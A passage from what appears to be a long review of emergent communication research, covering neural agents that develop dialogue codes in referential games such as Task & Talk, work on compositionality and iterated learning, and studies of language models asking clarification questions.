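| 10 insects | 70 | 7 | 10% | 16.9%, or 27.4% with attention |

The first figure is an average over six training runs, which differed very little. In the same runs, the receiver's top choice was correct 86.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% by chance.

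The number of bits per message made little difference for familiar mammals, as expected, since six bits are enough to number all 60. On unseen mammals, accuracy rose with message size and reached 45% at 32 bits. Evtimova and colleagues suggest that a narrow channel forces the agents to use a code specialised for the training animals, while a wider one allows descriptions that also apply to new animals.

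Attention, a mechanism that lets an agent concentrate on particular words or parts of a picture, raised accuracy on insects by more than ten points, but at 27.4% the agents were still not reliably conveying even that the animal was an insect. A pair that could only tell insects from mammals would succeed 70% of the time, because its receiver could fill its seven places with insects chosen at random from the ten.

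As a control, Evtimova and colleagues froze the sender at its random starting weights and trained only the receiver. Even an untrained network gives different outputs for different pictures, so the receiver learned something from the messages. It did much worse than receivers trained together with their senders, which shows that those agents had developed a protocol suited to the task. The control doesn't show whether the agents needed a conversation, because training would also improve a sender that sent only one message.

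### Longer conversations for harder animals

Evtimova and colleagues expected the agents to talk longer about difficult animals. They measured each mammal's ease by how well a separate image classifier recognised it, and compared this with the average length of conversations about it. The correlation was −0.81, so conversations about easier animals tended to be shorter, as expected. As a conversation went on, similar but wrong animals lost probability relative to the right one.

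This is good evidence that the receiver had learned to stop when it was confident, but weaker evidence that it continued because further messages helped. A confusing photograph produces an unclear first message, which leaves the receiver unsure, and an unsure receiver might continue even if later messages added nothing. Forcing the receiver to guess after the first message, and comparing its accuracy on the hardest animals with its accuracy in full conversations, would help separate the two explanations.

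### Does the receiver ask questions?

Evtimova and colleagues also argue that the receiver asks more specific questions as a conversation goes on. They measured the entropy of the messages and found that the receiver's became more predictable while the sender's became less so. They interpret this to mean that the receiver has fewer questions left to ask, and that the specific ones that remain can be answered in more ways.

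Other explanations fit the same curves. The receiver might come to send much the same message late in every conversation. The sender might be less certain in later rounds because it had less practice with them, as many training conversations ended earlier. The claim that specific questions have more possible answers is also doubtful, since "Does it have stripes?" has two possible answers and the more general "What does it look like?" has many.

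Counting how many candidates each answer rules out would be a more direct test. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) does this with language models that ask yes-or-no questions about a hidden item. After each answer, another agent removes the candidates that no longer fit, and the reduction gives the information gained, which is one bit if half the candidates are removed.

Evtimova and colleagues report no test that scrambles the receiver's messages, for instance by swapping in messages from other games. If accuracy held up after such a swap, the sender would not be using information in the receiver's messages about the current game. The choice of substitute matters because a sender without memory can't count rounds. The receiver's messages might serve only as a counter, triggering the second part of a fixed description and then the third. A message from the same round of another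 game would keep that counter working but carry no information about the current game. If accuracy survived this swap but collapsed with random bits, the receiver's messages were probably serving only as a counter.

The two agents may not share a language. Evtimova and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the game stops the agents from dividing the possible messages between themselves, and suggest letting more than two agents exchange roles.

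### More rounds or just more bits?

In Guess Who?, the program dealt new faces every time, so the asker knew something that the answerer needed. But in games with familiar animals, Evtimova and colleagues' receiver always has the same 60 descriptions. Over many games, the sender can learn which mammals it has to tell apart and give each its own code. A single 32-bit message has more than four billion possible values, far more than 60 mammals require.

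Evtimova and colleagues don't report a one-round baseline with equal total bandwidth, which would show whether the conversation adds anything. In ten rounds, the sender can transmit 320 bits, and the receiver's nine replies bring the total to 608. If a single 608-bit message worked equally well, the benefit of more rounds would come from their extra capacity. If the conversation worked better, the replies were probably helping the sender choose what to send.

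A later version of the game suggests that the replies often add little. In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai (2026) gave the sender sounds and the receiver pictures, with six categories to tell apart. They found that the first message carried enough information for high accuracy.

Their results with one-bit messages are more informative. One bit can divide six equally common categories into only two groups, so a receiver that gets a single bit can be right at most 2/6 of the time, or 33%. In a conversation, the receiver can ask two different questions by sending a 0 or a 1, and the two answers together form four patterns, which raises the maximum to 4/6, or 67%. With up to ten rounds available, the agents scored 34%, and 36% when both worked from sounds, so they gained almost nothing from the extra rounds.

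In another of Pitzer and Mihai's experiments, a reply did seem to help. They took a sender that had learned to communicate with a receiver that worked from pictures, and trained it further with a receiver that worked from sounds. After 15 passes through the data, accuracy was 75% with the new partner and 78% with the old one. Accuracy with the new partner jumped after the first exchange, perhaps because the reply showed the sender which receiver it was communicating with, which it could not have inferred from its own input.

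*Over-communicate no more* (2022) compares step-by-step messages with a single message at the start, in a task where a speaker guides a listener through a maze. When the listener could see nothing, only the pairs that communicated step by step solved the maze. But the single message contained at most three symbols, while the step-by-step speakers could keep sending symbols as the listener moved, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

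In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) had language models play games in which each player had 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) in total, whether the conversation lasted 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. The players can spread any two-turn conversation over more turns, so extra turns shouldn't make a good pair worse. In the game most like the one with mammals, one player described a photograph and the other tried to pick it out of six. All five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did worse as the number of turns increased, and newer Gemini models showed similar trends.

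The main problem was stopping too early. With 16 turns available, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average, even though the instructions told players to ask if they were unsure. People in a similar game with 12 wrong pictures succeeded 86 to 91% of the time, more often than the models. They took 5.5 short turns on average and used about 60 words in total. The comparison is rough because the people spoke aloud, had no limit on turns and always had a matching picture to find.

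### Repeating a message or asking again

Conversation has a clearer purpose when messages can get lost. In *Emergent Communication with Conversational Repair*, Nikolaus (2024) points out that Evtimova and colleagues' channel has no noise, so their agents had no reason to develop repair, the ways people prevent or fix misunderstandings. A speaker can add redundancy so that the listener can still understand a damaged message, or the listener can ask again.

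Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, studied redundancy in a one-message game. The speaker describes a photograph in ten symbols, and the channel replaces some of them with a marker for "unknown". The speaker never finds out which symbols were lost. Some agents trained without noise and others with half the symbols missing on average. The researchers then tested both with 1,024 candidate photographs:

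| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with half the symbols missing |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 99% | 11% |
| With half the symbols missing | 99% | 82% |

With 4,096 candidates, agents trained with noise still scored about 75% when five of the ten symbols were lost, while agents trained without noise fell to that level when only one was lost. The agents trained with noise had evidently spread the information across the message. The listener had no way to reply, so this doesn't show that the agents preferred redundancy to asking again.

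Repeating symbols only on request can take fewer symbols than always repeating them. Suppose a channel loses half of all symbols. If the sender transmits every symbol three times, each symbol gets through 87.5% of the time. If the sender transmits it once and repeats it only on request, up to twice, it gets through equally often but takes $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = 1.75$ transmissions on average. This requires extra rounds and a reliable channel for the requests.

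Nikolaus tested this kind of exchange by letting the receiver send back one bit after each of the sender's symbols. Pairs with this feedback beat pairs without it at every nonzero noise level he tried. When the channel lost 70% of symbols, ten-symbol messages with feedback beat twenty-symbol messages without it. Each symbol and each reply was one bit, so both set-ups exchanged about 20 bits. This is close to the equal-bandwidth test missing from the mammal game, but noise affected only the sender's symbols, so the feedback bits were more reliable.

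The receivers' replies partly echoed the sender's messages and partly reflected the objects the receiver was choosing between. They showed almost no correlation with whether a symbol had gone missing, so the receivers were not simply asking for repeats. When Nikolaus pushed receivers to report only missing symbols, the pairs did better than pairs without feedback but worse than pairs whose receivers were free to develop their own replies.

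*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) measures how much a correction helps. After a mismatch between two agents, the experimenters either silenced the correcting message or replaced it with one from another game. Either change made the receiver about 8 percentage points less accurate about its partner's state, with a drop in all ten training runs. Later corrections helped little because the receiver already had a stable estimate.

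Vital and colleagues propose giving agents both options, so that they can weigh the chance of success against the cost of another round.

### Learning when a question is worth asking

Language models can already ask for clarification. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents that had joined new partners sometimes asked what a coded message meant. They asked less often when they could see more of the earlier messages, and each further level of access roughly halved the rate of questions about compound terms.

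Judging when to ask is harder. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a test from shopping conversations in which a customer may say "that jacket" when several are in view. The model gets a list of the objects the customer could mean and may ask up to three questions about features such as brand or position. It earns 1 for the right object, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question. This gives it a direct incentive to keep the conversation short, which the receiver in the mammal game lacks.

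Without special training, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 asked something in 52% of the cases that needed no question, and failed to ask in 74% of the ambiguous ones. Its average reward was 0.486, less than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking. Khebour and Krishnaswamy then compared four ways of training it. The table shows how often each version asked the right number of questions and also found the right object:

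| Training method | Cases needing two questions | Cases needing three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating an ideal asker that knows the answer | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| GRPO: rewarding whole conversations | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer: estimating the value of each message | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE: training only the choice between asking and answering | 85.3% | 56.2% |

All three reinforcement learning methods started from the imitation-trained model, so GRPO and ArCHer made it worse on these cases. GRPO runs into the same credit assignment problem as in the mammal game. BACE keeps track of the remaining candidates and trains a small add-on to choose between asking and answering, without changing how the model writes questions.

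More than 99% of BACE's decisions followed the rule of asking as long as more than one candidate remained. The scoring favours this rule. With two candidates left, a guess earns 0 on average, while asking a question that rules one out and then guessing earns 0.9. The penalty for such a question would have to exceed 1 before guessing immediately became better. The test therefore provides little evidence about cases where questions carry a large penalty. It also gives the model the list of candidates and a customer who always answers exactly, whereas real customers can be vague or mistaken.

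Other researchers reward individual questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives each question credit for the information it brings, plus a bonus that governs when to ask. The model asked useful questions but too few of them when trained with only the information credit, and asked more often but less productively with only the bonus. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) trains a model to ask about ambiguous pictures, and part of its reward depends on whether the reply changes the model's final answer. The model gains 0.5 if the answer changes and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. This part of the reward is therefore the same whether a question corrects a mistake or leads the model from a right answer to a wrong one.

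## Task & Talk: when a dialogue collapses into a one-way code

In the mammal game, the receiver always had the same list of descriptions, so a sender could learn what to say without using the replies. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, gave the asker private information that changes from game to game. They built on work by Abhishek Das and colleagues, who also trained agents to talk in English. Their own game, Task & Talk, runs as follows:

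1. The program picks one of 64 objects and shows it to the answerer. Each object has a colour, a shape and a style, with four possible values for each, so one object might be a green dotted square.
2. The program gives the asker a task, which is to report two of the three attributes in a certain order, such as colour and then style.
3. The asker sends one word and the answerer replies with one word.
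4. The agents repeat step 3 once.
5. The asker names two values. If both are right, both agents get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get −10.

Both networks learn by REINFORCE, and each treats the other as part of its environment. Unlike in Guess Who?, no gradient passes between them, so all four messages and the final answer share a single reward. Kottur and colleagues chose the large penalty because it made training faster.

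### How many bits a question saves

The answerer can't see which attributes matter, and the asker can't see the object. They can still solve the task with a one-way code if the answerer describes the whole object and the asker picks out the attributes it needs. Identifying one of 64 objects takes $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits.

With a question, the asker only has to indicate which of the three pairs of attributes it wants, since it can put the values in the right order itself. That takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. The answerer then identifies one of $4 \times 4 = 16$ pairs of values, which takes 4 bits, so the total is about 5.6 bits.

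This is a tiny saving, and it disappears if messages have to use whole bits, because the question then takes 2. It grows quickly with the number of attributes, though. For objects with $k$ attributes of four values each, the two methods need

$$\text{one-way: } 2k \text{ bits}, \qquad \text{question and answer: } \log_2 \frac{k(k-1)}{2} + 4 \text{ bits}.$$

With 20 attributes, a full description takes 40 bits, while a question and its answer together take about 11.6. With 1,000 attributes, the description takes 2,000 bits and the question and answer take about 23.

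The same pattern appears in communication complexity, the study of how many bits parties must exchange to compute something when each holds only part of the input. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes the INDEX problem, in which Alice has a string of $n$ bits and Bob wants to know the bit at one position. If Bob can speak, he sends the position, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and Alice replies with one bit. If only Alice can speak, a method that never fails needs $n$ bits. With fewer, two different strings would have to share a message, and Bob would give the same answer for both, even at a position where they differ. Even if a small error rate is allowed, the number of bits must still grow in proportion to $n$.

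Some problems need several messages in turn. In pointer chasing, Alice and Bob each have a table of $n$ entries, and each entry gives the number of an entry in the other's table. They must follow these pointers for $k$ steps. By taking turns, they can do it in $k$ messages with about $k \log_2 n$ bits in total. Nisan and Wigderson (1993), in *Rounds in communication complexity revisited*, proved that some problems require exponentially more bits if one fewer message is allowed. Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025), in *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction*, showed that even with no limit on messages, the number of bits needed for pointer chasing can't fall much below what the turn-taking method uses.

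A dialogue can require far less communication than a one-way code, but this affects what agents learn only if their reward depends on how much they communicate. Task & Talk has no penalty for using words, so the agents lose no reward by sending more information than they need.

### Three versions of the game

Kottur and colleagues trained agents on about 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, whose combinations of values were new to them. They varied the size of each agent's vocabulary, and in one version they also wiped the answerer's memory between rounds. In every version, the agents learned to answer correctly for all the training objects. Their results on new objects were very different:

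| Asker's words | Answerer's words | Answerer has memory | Both values right | At least one right | Average per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% | 79.5% | 53% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% | 88.4% | 63% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% | 94.9% | 85% |
| *Random guessing* | | | 6% | 44% | 25% |

The last column follows from the two before it, because their sum equals the sum of the success rates for the two values.

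When each agent had 64 words, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and named the whole object with its two replies. Replying 14 then 31 meant a red filled triangle, and so did 40 then 1. Two replies from 64 words give 4,096 sequences, or 64 for every object, which allowed many such synonyms. The dialogue had collapsed into a one-way code, much as in Lewis's signalling game. The agents had no agreed name for a new object, which explains most of their failures. But they got 53% of individual values right, about twice the rate of guessing, so their names can't have been entirely arbitrary.

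With 3 words for the asker and 12 for the answerer, the collapse was only partial. Kottur and colleagues expected the agents to develop a word for each attribute and a word for each of the 12 values. Instead, the asker's first word indicated a pair of attributes: X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style. Its second word followed no consistent pattern. The answerer then used two replies together to identify one of the 16 pairs of values, and the second reply could not be interpreted without the first. Two replies from 12 words give 144 sequences, enough to name all 64 objects, so the answerer could have ignored the question here too. The agents did use the question, but their code still didn't break down into parts that they could recombine for new objects.

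**With 3 and 4 words and no memory**, the agents developed a compositional language, in which parts of a message stand for parts of the meaning. X asked for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style. Suppose the object is a solid blue triangle and the asker needs its shape and colour. The asker sends Y and gets 1, which means "triangle" in reply to Y. It then sends X and gets 1 again, which means "blue" in reply to X.

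Kottur and colleagues drew all the possible conversations as a tree that branches at each word. In this version, it has $3 \times 4 \times 3 \times 4 = 144$ endpoints, compared with nearly 17 million when both agents have 64 words. For the shape and colour task, the asker always sends Y and then X, which leaves 16 endpoints:

| | 1 after X | 2 after X | 3 after X | 4 after X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
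| **1 after Y** | blue triangle | purple triangle | green triangle | red triangle |
| **2 after Y** | blue square | purple square | green square | red square |
| **3 after Y** | blue circle | purple circle | green circle | red circle |
| **4 after Y** | blue star | purple star | green star | red star |

Each endpoint covers four objects that differ only in style, which is irrelevant to this task. The researchers tracked how the language developed by checking when each branch came to contain only the right objects. The asker settled on a first word for five of the six tasks after about 20 passes of training, but took about 170 for the sixth (style, then colour). Accuracy rose from 40% to 80% over a span of 25 passes, when the agents learned most of their word meanings.

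### Why four words and no memory force a dialogue

With a vocabulary of four words, the answerer can give 16 different sequences of two one-word replies, which is also the number of possible value pairs in one task. That is too few to give each of the 64 objects its own sequence, so the answerer's replies have to depend on the question.

The small vocabulary doesn't by itself require a compositional code. If the answerer remembers the first question, it can assign the 16 sequences to the 16 pairs of values in any order. There are $16!$ ways to do this, about 21 trillion, and all of them earn the same reward. Only $2 \times 4! \times 4! = 1{,}152$ of them, about one in 18 billion, use one reply for each attribute.

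Removing the answerer's memory rules out the rest, at least for agents that make no mistakes and choose their questions only according to the task. The answerer's reply then depends only on the object and the current question. Repeating a question would bring the same reply, so the asker needs two different words for each task. The two replies have to distinguish 16 pairs of values with exactly 16 sequences, so they can't also carry information about the third attribute. The three pairs of attributes also need three different pairs of words, so each word has to be used for two of them. If the asker uses X both for colour and shape and for colour and style, the reply to X can depend only on colour, the attribute the two tasks share.

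This reasoning covers only the objects that the agents trained on. A network can follow the code perfectly for those objects and still misjudge an unfamiliar combination. Kottur and colleagues found that in most errors on new objects, the asker sent the right questions but the answerer gave a wrong value.

Memory let words take on more meanings in Guess Who? and helped the agents win, but in Task & Talk the same flexibility allows codes that work in training without generalizing to new objects.

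### Vocabulary or memory?

Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's vocabulary from 12 words to 4 and removed its memory at the same time, so their results can't show which change mattered. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (Cogswell, Lu and colleagues, 2019) tested the two missing combinations, a small vocabulary with memory and a 64-word vocabulary without it. For single pairs of agents, removing memory made no difference with either vocabulary. In larger groups, removing memory helped slightly with the small vocabulary and hurt somewhat with the large one. The smaller vocabulary therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement. Networks with a small vocabulary and memory could use any of 21 trillion codes, yet they seem more likely to learn regular ones.

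Cogswell and colleagues also found two weaknesses in the original test. Results varied considerably between training runs and between sets of test objects, a variation Kottur and colleagues had not reported. The test had only about a dozen objects, so failing on one of them in all six tasks lowers the score by about eight points. Agents can also do well on random test objects with a code that is only partly compositional. If they had one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled", they could describe a red filled triangle they had never seen, without having a word for "red".

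Their harder test holds back every object with certain pairs of values, such as all those that are both green and dotted. Agents scored much lower on it, so the 74.4% in the original experiment probably overstates how well those agents had separated the attributes.

Kottur and colleagues concluded that a limited vocabulary seems necessary for a non-trivial dialogue. In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) expected compositional codes to emerge only within a range of channel and network sizes. They found evidence for the lower limit of that range but not for the upper one.

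Dividing information among more senders may also produce a compositional code. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), several senders each see part of a sequence of video frames. The code was compositional in all 80 training runs with four senders, but in only 54% of runs with two. With a single sender that had 625 possible messages, it was compositional in 7 of 20 runs. The paper treats this sender's capacity as equal to that of the four combined, but each of the four can send two symbols from a vocabulary of five, for 390,625 combinations in total. Extra capacity could therefore explain part of their advantage.

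### Does generalisation need a compositional code?

In Task & Talk, the most compositional language also worked best on new objects. This fits a common assumption in the field, that agents need such a language to describe new combinations. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, tested it in a one-message game where the receiver has to reconstruct every attribute of an object. They used two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each. One of their measures of how compositional a code is, called positional disentanglement, checks whether each position in a message is about a single attribute:

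$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

Here $L$ is the number of symbols in a message, $s_j$ is the symbol in position $j$, and its entropy $H(s_j)$ measures how much it varies. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the symbol reveals about an attribute, and $a_1^j$ and $a_2^j$ are the attributes it reveals the most and second most about. A code scores 1 if the first symbol always gives the colour and the second always gives the shape, and 0 if every symbol reveals equally much about both.

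Chaabouni and colleagues tried 141 combinations of object types and channel sizes. Compositionality and accuracy on new objects were significantly correlated in only four of them. In a set of runs with 10,000 possible objects, codes with over 98% accuracy on new objects had posdis scores from 0.02 to 0.72. So a code can extend to new combinations without being compositional by this measure. Compositional codes that did not extend to new combinations were less common. Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on posdis, 90% had more than 80% accuracy on new objects.

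The number of objects mattered much more. Accuracy on new combinations rose with the number of objects, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Chaabouni and colleagues name the Task & Talk experiment as one that should be repeated with many more objects before anyone concludes that networks need special restrictions. Agents can easily memorise a name for each of 51 or so training objects, but memorising thousands is much harder. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents also needed spare channel capacity. In the runs that produced codes able to handle new objects, the channel had to allow on average about six times as many messages as there were objects before the agents could learn the training set. Kottur and colleagues' most successful version had no spare capacity, so its tight vocabulary may work only with few objects. The comparison isn't exact, because Chaabouni and colleagues' receivers had to recover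 the whole object and couldn't ask questions.

The weak correlation may be partly due to the measures. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that invented languages contain a lot of variation, such as synonyms and words whose meaning depends on context, and that common measures wrongly count this as a lack of structure. Human languages vary in the same ways and are still compositional. By this argument, the two names for a red filled triangle in the 64-word game aren't evidence that its code lacks structure, though its poor results on new objects still are.

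Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, trace the problem to training. They split the agents' loss into two parts, one for how well the messages identify the objects and one for how well the receiver has adapted to its particular sender. A receiver can overfit by learning its sender's habits on the training objects without learning anything that applies to new ones. When the researchers limited this overfitting, the codes became more compositional and worked better on new objects. This suggests that compositionality and generalization can share a cause even where neither produces the other.

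Networks do benefit from structure when someone else supplies the language. In *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) taught ten artificial languages, which groups of people had invented to describe moving shapes, to 1,000 small networks and GPT-3.5. The more compositional the language, the more systematically the networks named new scenes, and the more their names resembled those chosen by human learners. The researchers scored new names by whether similar scenes got similar names, rather than by success in a game, and an irregular language has few patterns for learners to generalize. Agents that invent a language together can instead share an irregular code that works for them but is hard for outsiders to learn.

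### Replacing agents generation by generation

Linguists have long argued that human language gets much of its structure from being passed from one generation to the next. Each generation learns from limited examples, so patterns that are easy to learn survive. Cogswell and colleagues applied this idea to Task & Talk. They trained five askers and five answerers in random pairs, and every 25,000 passes through the data they reset one asker and one answerer to random weights. The reset agents learned only by playing with agents that already had a language, and they earned rewards sooner if they adopted it.

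On the harder test, accuracy rose from 13% to 46% in the best configuration. Training with replacement beat training without it for every combination of vocabulary and memory, and it made little difference whether the researchers reset the oldest, worst or random agents. The groups without replacement trained for just as long, so extra training can't explain the gain. Larger groups without replacement usually did better than single pairs, but the difference was clear only when the answerer had memory.

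The newcomers seemed to learn from the older agents. Answerers in the same group used much more similar words than answerers from separate groups. In one case, a recently reset answerer made the same mistakes as an older one, failing on green circles, purple circles and red triangles. In that group's code for shape and colour, the answerer's first reply gave the shape and the second gave the colour, so "0 3" meant a blue circle whatever its style.

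Chaabouni and colleagues tested newcomers more directly. They froze senders whose codes already worked on new objects and trained new receivers from scratch. Receivers tended to learn more compositional codes faster. The rank correlation between posdis and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers with the original design, 0.71 for smaller receivers and 0.35 for receivers with a different design. But the advantage depends on the task. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov, 2020) found tasks in which agents learned non-compositional languages just as fast or faster. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) points out that the researchers designed the languages in that experiment, which gave them direct control over the structure.

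Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, worked out mathematically why repeated learning can help. In their model, each generation learns from the previous generation's outputs but stops before it has learned everything. The networks are simple enough that the researchers can describe a language as a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength $\pi$. In a network with one hidden layer, a pattern in generation $G$ grows according to

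$$\pi_G(t) = \frac{\pi_{G-1}}{1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{\pi_{G-1}}{\pi_0}\right)e^{-2\lambda_G t/\tau}}$$

where $\pi_{G-1}$ is the strength that the previous generation reached, $\pi_0$ is the small starting value, $t$ is training time and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The learning speed $\lambda_G$ is proportional to $\pi_{G-1}$, so a pattern that one generation learns weakly takes the next generation longer to learn.

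For example, suppose one pattern has strength 1 and another has strength 0.5, with $\pi_0 = 0.001$, $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda_G = \pi_{G-1}$, and each generation stops at $t = 8$. Over four generations, the weaker pattern falls to 0.43, 0.30, 0.08 and then 0.004, while the stronger one stays above 0.999. In the family of languages that Jarvis and colleagues studied, the compositional pattern is always the strongest, so it survives while irregular ones fade. A network without a hidden layer learns all patterns at once and gradually loses them all.

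The model leaves out the game and its rewards, and its networks can't produce new words or structure. It can therefore explain how a partly regular language becomes more regular, but not how the regularity first arises. The 64-word code in Task & Talk may have had enough regularity for this process to start, since the agents got about half of the individual values right on objects they had never seen.

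## Shared languages among agents that both speak and listen

In the games described so far, each agent had a fixed role. The asker in Task & Talk never answered a question, and Evtimova and colleagues' receiver never described an animal. People take turns speaking and listening, and can produce the messages they understand. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) suggests that neural agents' codes differ from those people develop in experiments partly because the agents don't switch roles and lack human memory limits.

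### Why two agents can keep two codes

Suppose agents A and B play Lewis's game with two boxes and take turns as the sender. For the left box, A raises a red flag and B raises a blue one, and each has learned to read the other's flags. They win every game, although neither would understand its own signals. They are rewarded for reading each other correctly, not for using the same code. With ten objects and ten symbols, there are 10! (about 3.6 million) possible one-to-one codes, so the two agents' codes would almost never match by chance.

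Designers can link speaking and listening when they build an agent. In *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Van Eecke and Beuls (2020) describe an older tradition of "language games", begun by Luc Steels in the 1990s, in which any member of a population can be the speaker or the hearer. They list integrated speaking and listening among the features that are hard to carry over to reinforcement learning.

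A third agent can also link how an agent speaks to how it listens. If A and B both speak to C, and C can't tell who is speaking, C's task is easiest when A and B use the same code. The same holds for each pair speaking to the third agent. If all three come to use the same code, A can understand its own messages, because it has learned to read that code from B and C. With only two agents, there is no such pressure to share a code, even if they switch roles, because A only hears B.

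### Choosing a tool for a fruit

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, tested two agents that could play either role. Their game runs as follows:

1. The program draws a fruit and two tools. It gives the fruit to one agent and the tools to the other at random, and picks one of them to start.
2. The agent whose turn it is either chooses a tool, which ends the game, or continues.
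3. If it continues, it sends one of ten symbols, and the turn passes to the other agent.
4. If the chosen tool is the better one for the fruit, both agents get a reward of 1. If it is the worse one, or if nobody has chosen after 20 turns, both get 0.

The agents receive lists of properties rather than pictures, and a fixed formula scores how well each tool suits each fruit. For example, a crunchiness of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the score of a tool with a blade, but only 0.35 to the score of a tool with a head, such as a hammer. Both agents learn by REINFORCE. The table shows how often they chose the better tool, with results for kinds of fruit absent from training in brackets:

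| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 84.8% (84.0%) | 96.9% (94.5%) |
| With memory | 88.5% (87.7%) | 97.4% (95.3%) |

Guessing would succeed half the time. Silent agents do much better because some tools suit most fruits, so the agent with the tools can pick the one that is more useful on average. For agents with memory, messages cut the error rate from 11.5% to 2.6%. These averages include only training runs that scored above 85% in validation, so they don't show how often training failed.

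Silent agents with memory also learned to communicate by timing. For example, the agent with the tools might continue only if its first tool had a round end, and the other agent could take the delay as information.

### Did information flow both ways?

Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how much a message $m_t^A$ from A changes what B does next:

$$\text{ME}_t^{A \to B} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_{t+1}^B \mid m_t^A)\;\|\;\tilde p(z_{t+1}^B)\big)$$

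Here $z_{t+1}^B$ is B's next choice and message together, and $\tilde p$ is the average distribution of B's behavior if all ten symbols were equally likely to arrive. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the two distributions differ, and is zero if the message makes no difference. The symbols get equal weight because, if A nearly always sends "u" and B always repeats what it hears, a measure based on A's usual messages would show almost no influence.

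A game counted as two-way if each agent influenced the other by more than 0.1 at least once. This happened in 78% of games between agents with memory, and in under 4% of games when the researchers blocked the messages. The agent with the fruit had more influence (3.0 on average, against 1.8 for its partner), probably because its partner usually made the choice and needed to know which fruit it was.

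A change in B's next message counts as influence even if it never affects the choice of tool, so this measure alone doesn't prove that the dialogue was useful in both directions. The success rates are better evidence. The agent with the fruit made the final choice in 19% of games. Without any information about the tools, it would have been right half the time, and the pair could have won at most $0.81 + 0.19 \times 0.5 = 90.5\%$ of games. They won 97.4%, so the agent with the fruit was learning something about the tools, through messages or timing.

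Another network, given the messages, identified the fruit 37% of the time, compared with 6% for guesses based on frequency, and the first tool 31% of the time, compared with 9%. So the messages carried information about both agents' objects.

### Two agents, two codes

Bouchacourt and Baroni tested whether the agents used the same code by replacing one of them with a copy of the other. Success fell from 97% to 67%. This was well below the 88.5% that agents achieved without any messages, so the copy was evidently misreading its own symbols.

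They then trained a network to identify the fruit from games in which A had it, and tested it on games in which B had it. Accuracy dropped from over 40% to 6 or 7%, no better than guessing. Switching roles at random had not produced a shared language. Each agent had its own way of speaking, which the other had learned to understand.

One remedy is to let agents practise by talking to themselves. Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza (2024) tried this in *NeLLCom-X* with agents that first learned a small artificial language and then talked to each other. Each agent had a speaking network and a listening network that shared their representations of words and meanings. One agent usually put the subject first, as in "Tom Jerry chase", and the other usually put the object first. Most sentences had no marker to distinguish the subject from the object.

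The pairs learned to communicate, but without solo practice, the agents became very bad at understanding their own messages. In many pairs, one agent came to put the subject first and the other the object, so "Tom Jerry chase" meant opposite things depending on who said it. Agents that practised with their own listening network after every ten turns with a partner continued to understand their own messages.

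Agents can succeed as both speaker and listener without having a single vocabulary. In *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (2020), agents that had practised with themselves could play the role opposite to the one they trained in, but words had different meanings in the two roles.

### Communities of three or more

In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) tested whether adding agents would produce a common code. They cut a picture of a coloured shape into two random parts and gave one part to each agent. In more than 80% of pictures, only one agent could see the shape. Both agents had the same ten captions and guessed which one fitted the picture. One agent then sent eight bits, the other replied with eight, and both guessed again. The reward was the number of correct guesses after the exchange minus the number before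 it, so the agents gained only if communication helped. The design allows for longer conversations, but these experiments used a single round.

Pairs did well together, but each agent's success with a copy of itself was about 10%, roughly the rate expected if the agent that saw the shape knew the answer and the other guessed among the ten captions. In communities of three, four, five, eight and ten, agents did as well with their own copies as with other members, so three agents were enough for a common code.

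The agents converged on a shared language even though the game didn't strictly require one, perhaps because a listener learns one code faster than two. Eight bits allow 256 messages, and there were only 56 combinations of shape and colour, so three agents could have used separate sets of messages. Larger communities didn't need more games per agent. In every case, average success reached 75% after each agent had played about 150,000 to 200,000 games.

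### When communities meet

Graesser and colleagues then trained two communities of ten separately and connected some of their members. Agents with a link to the other community learned to communicate with it first, but the others soon caught up without ever meeting an outsider. When games between communities were twice as frequent as games within them, success between the communities after 200,000 games depended on how many of the possible links existed:

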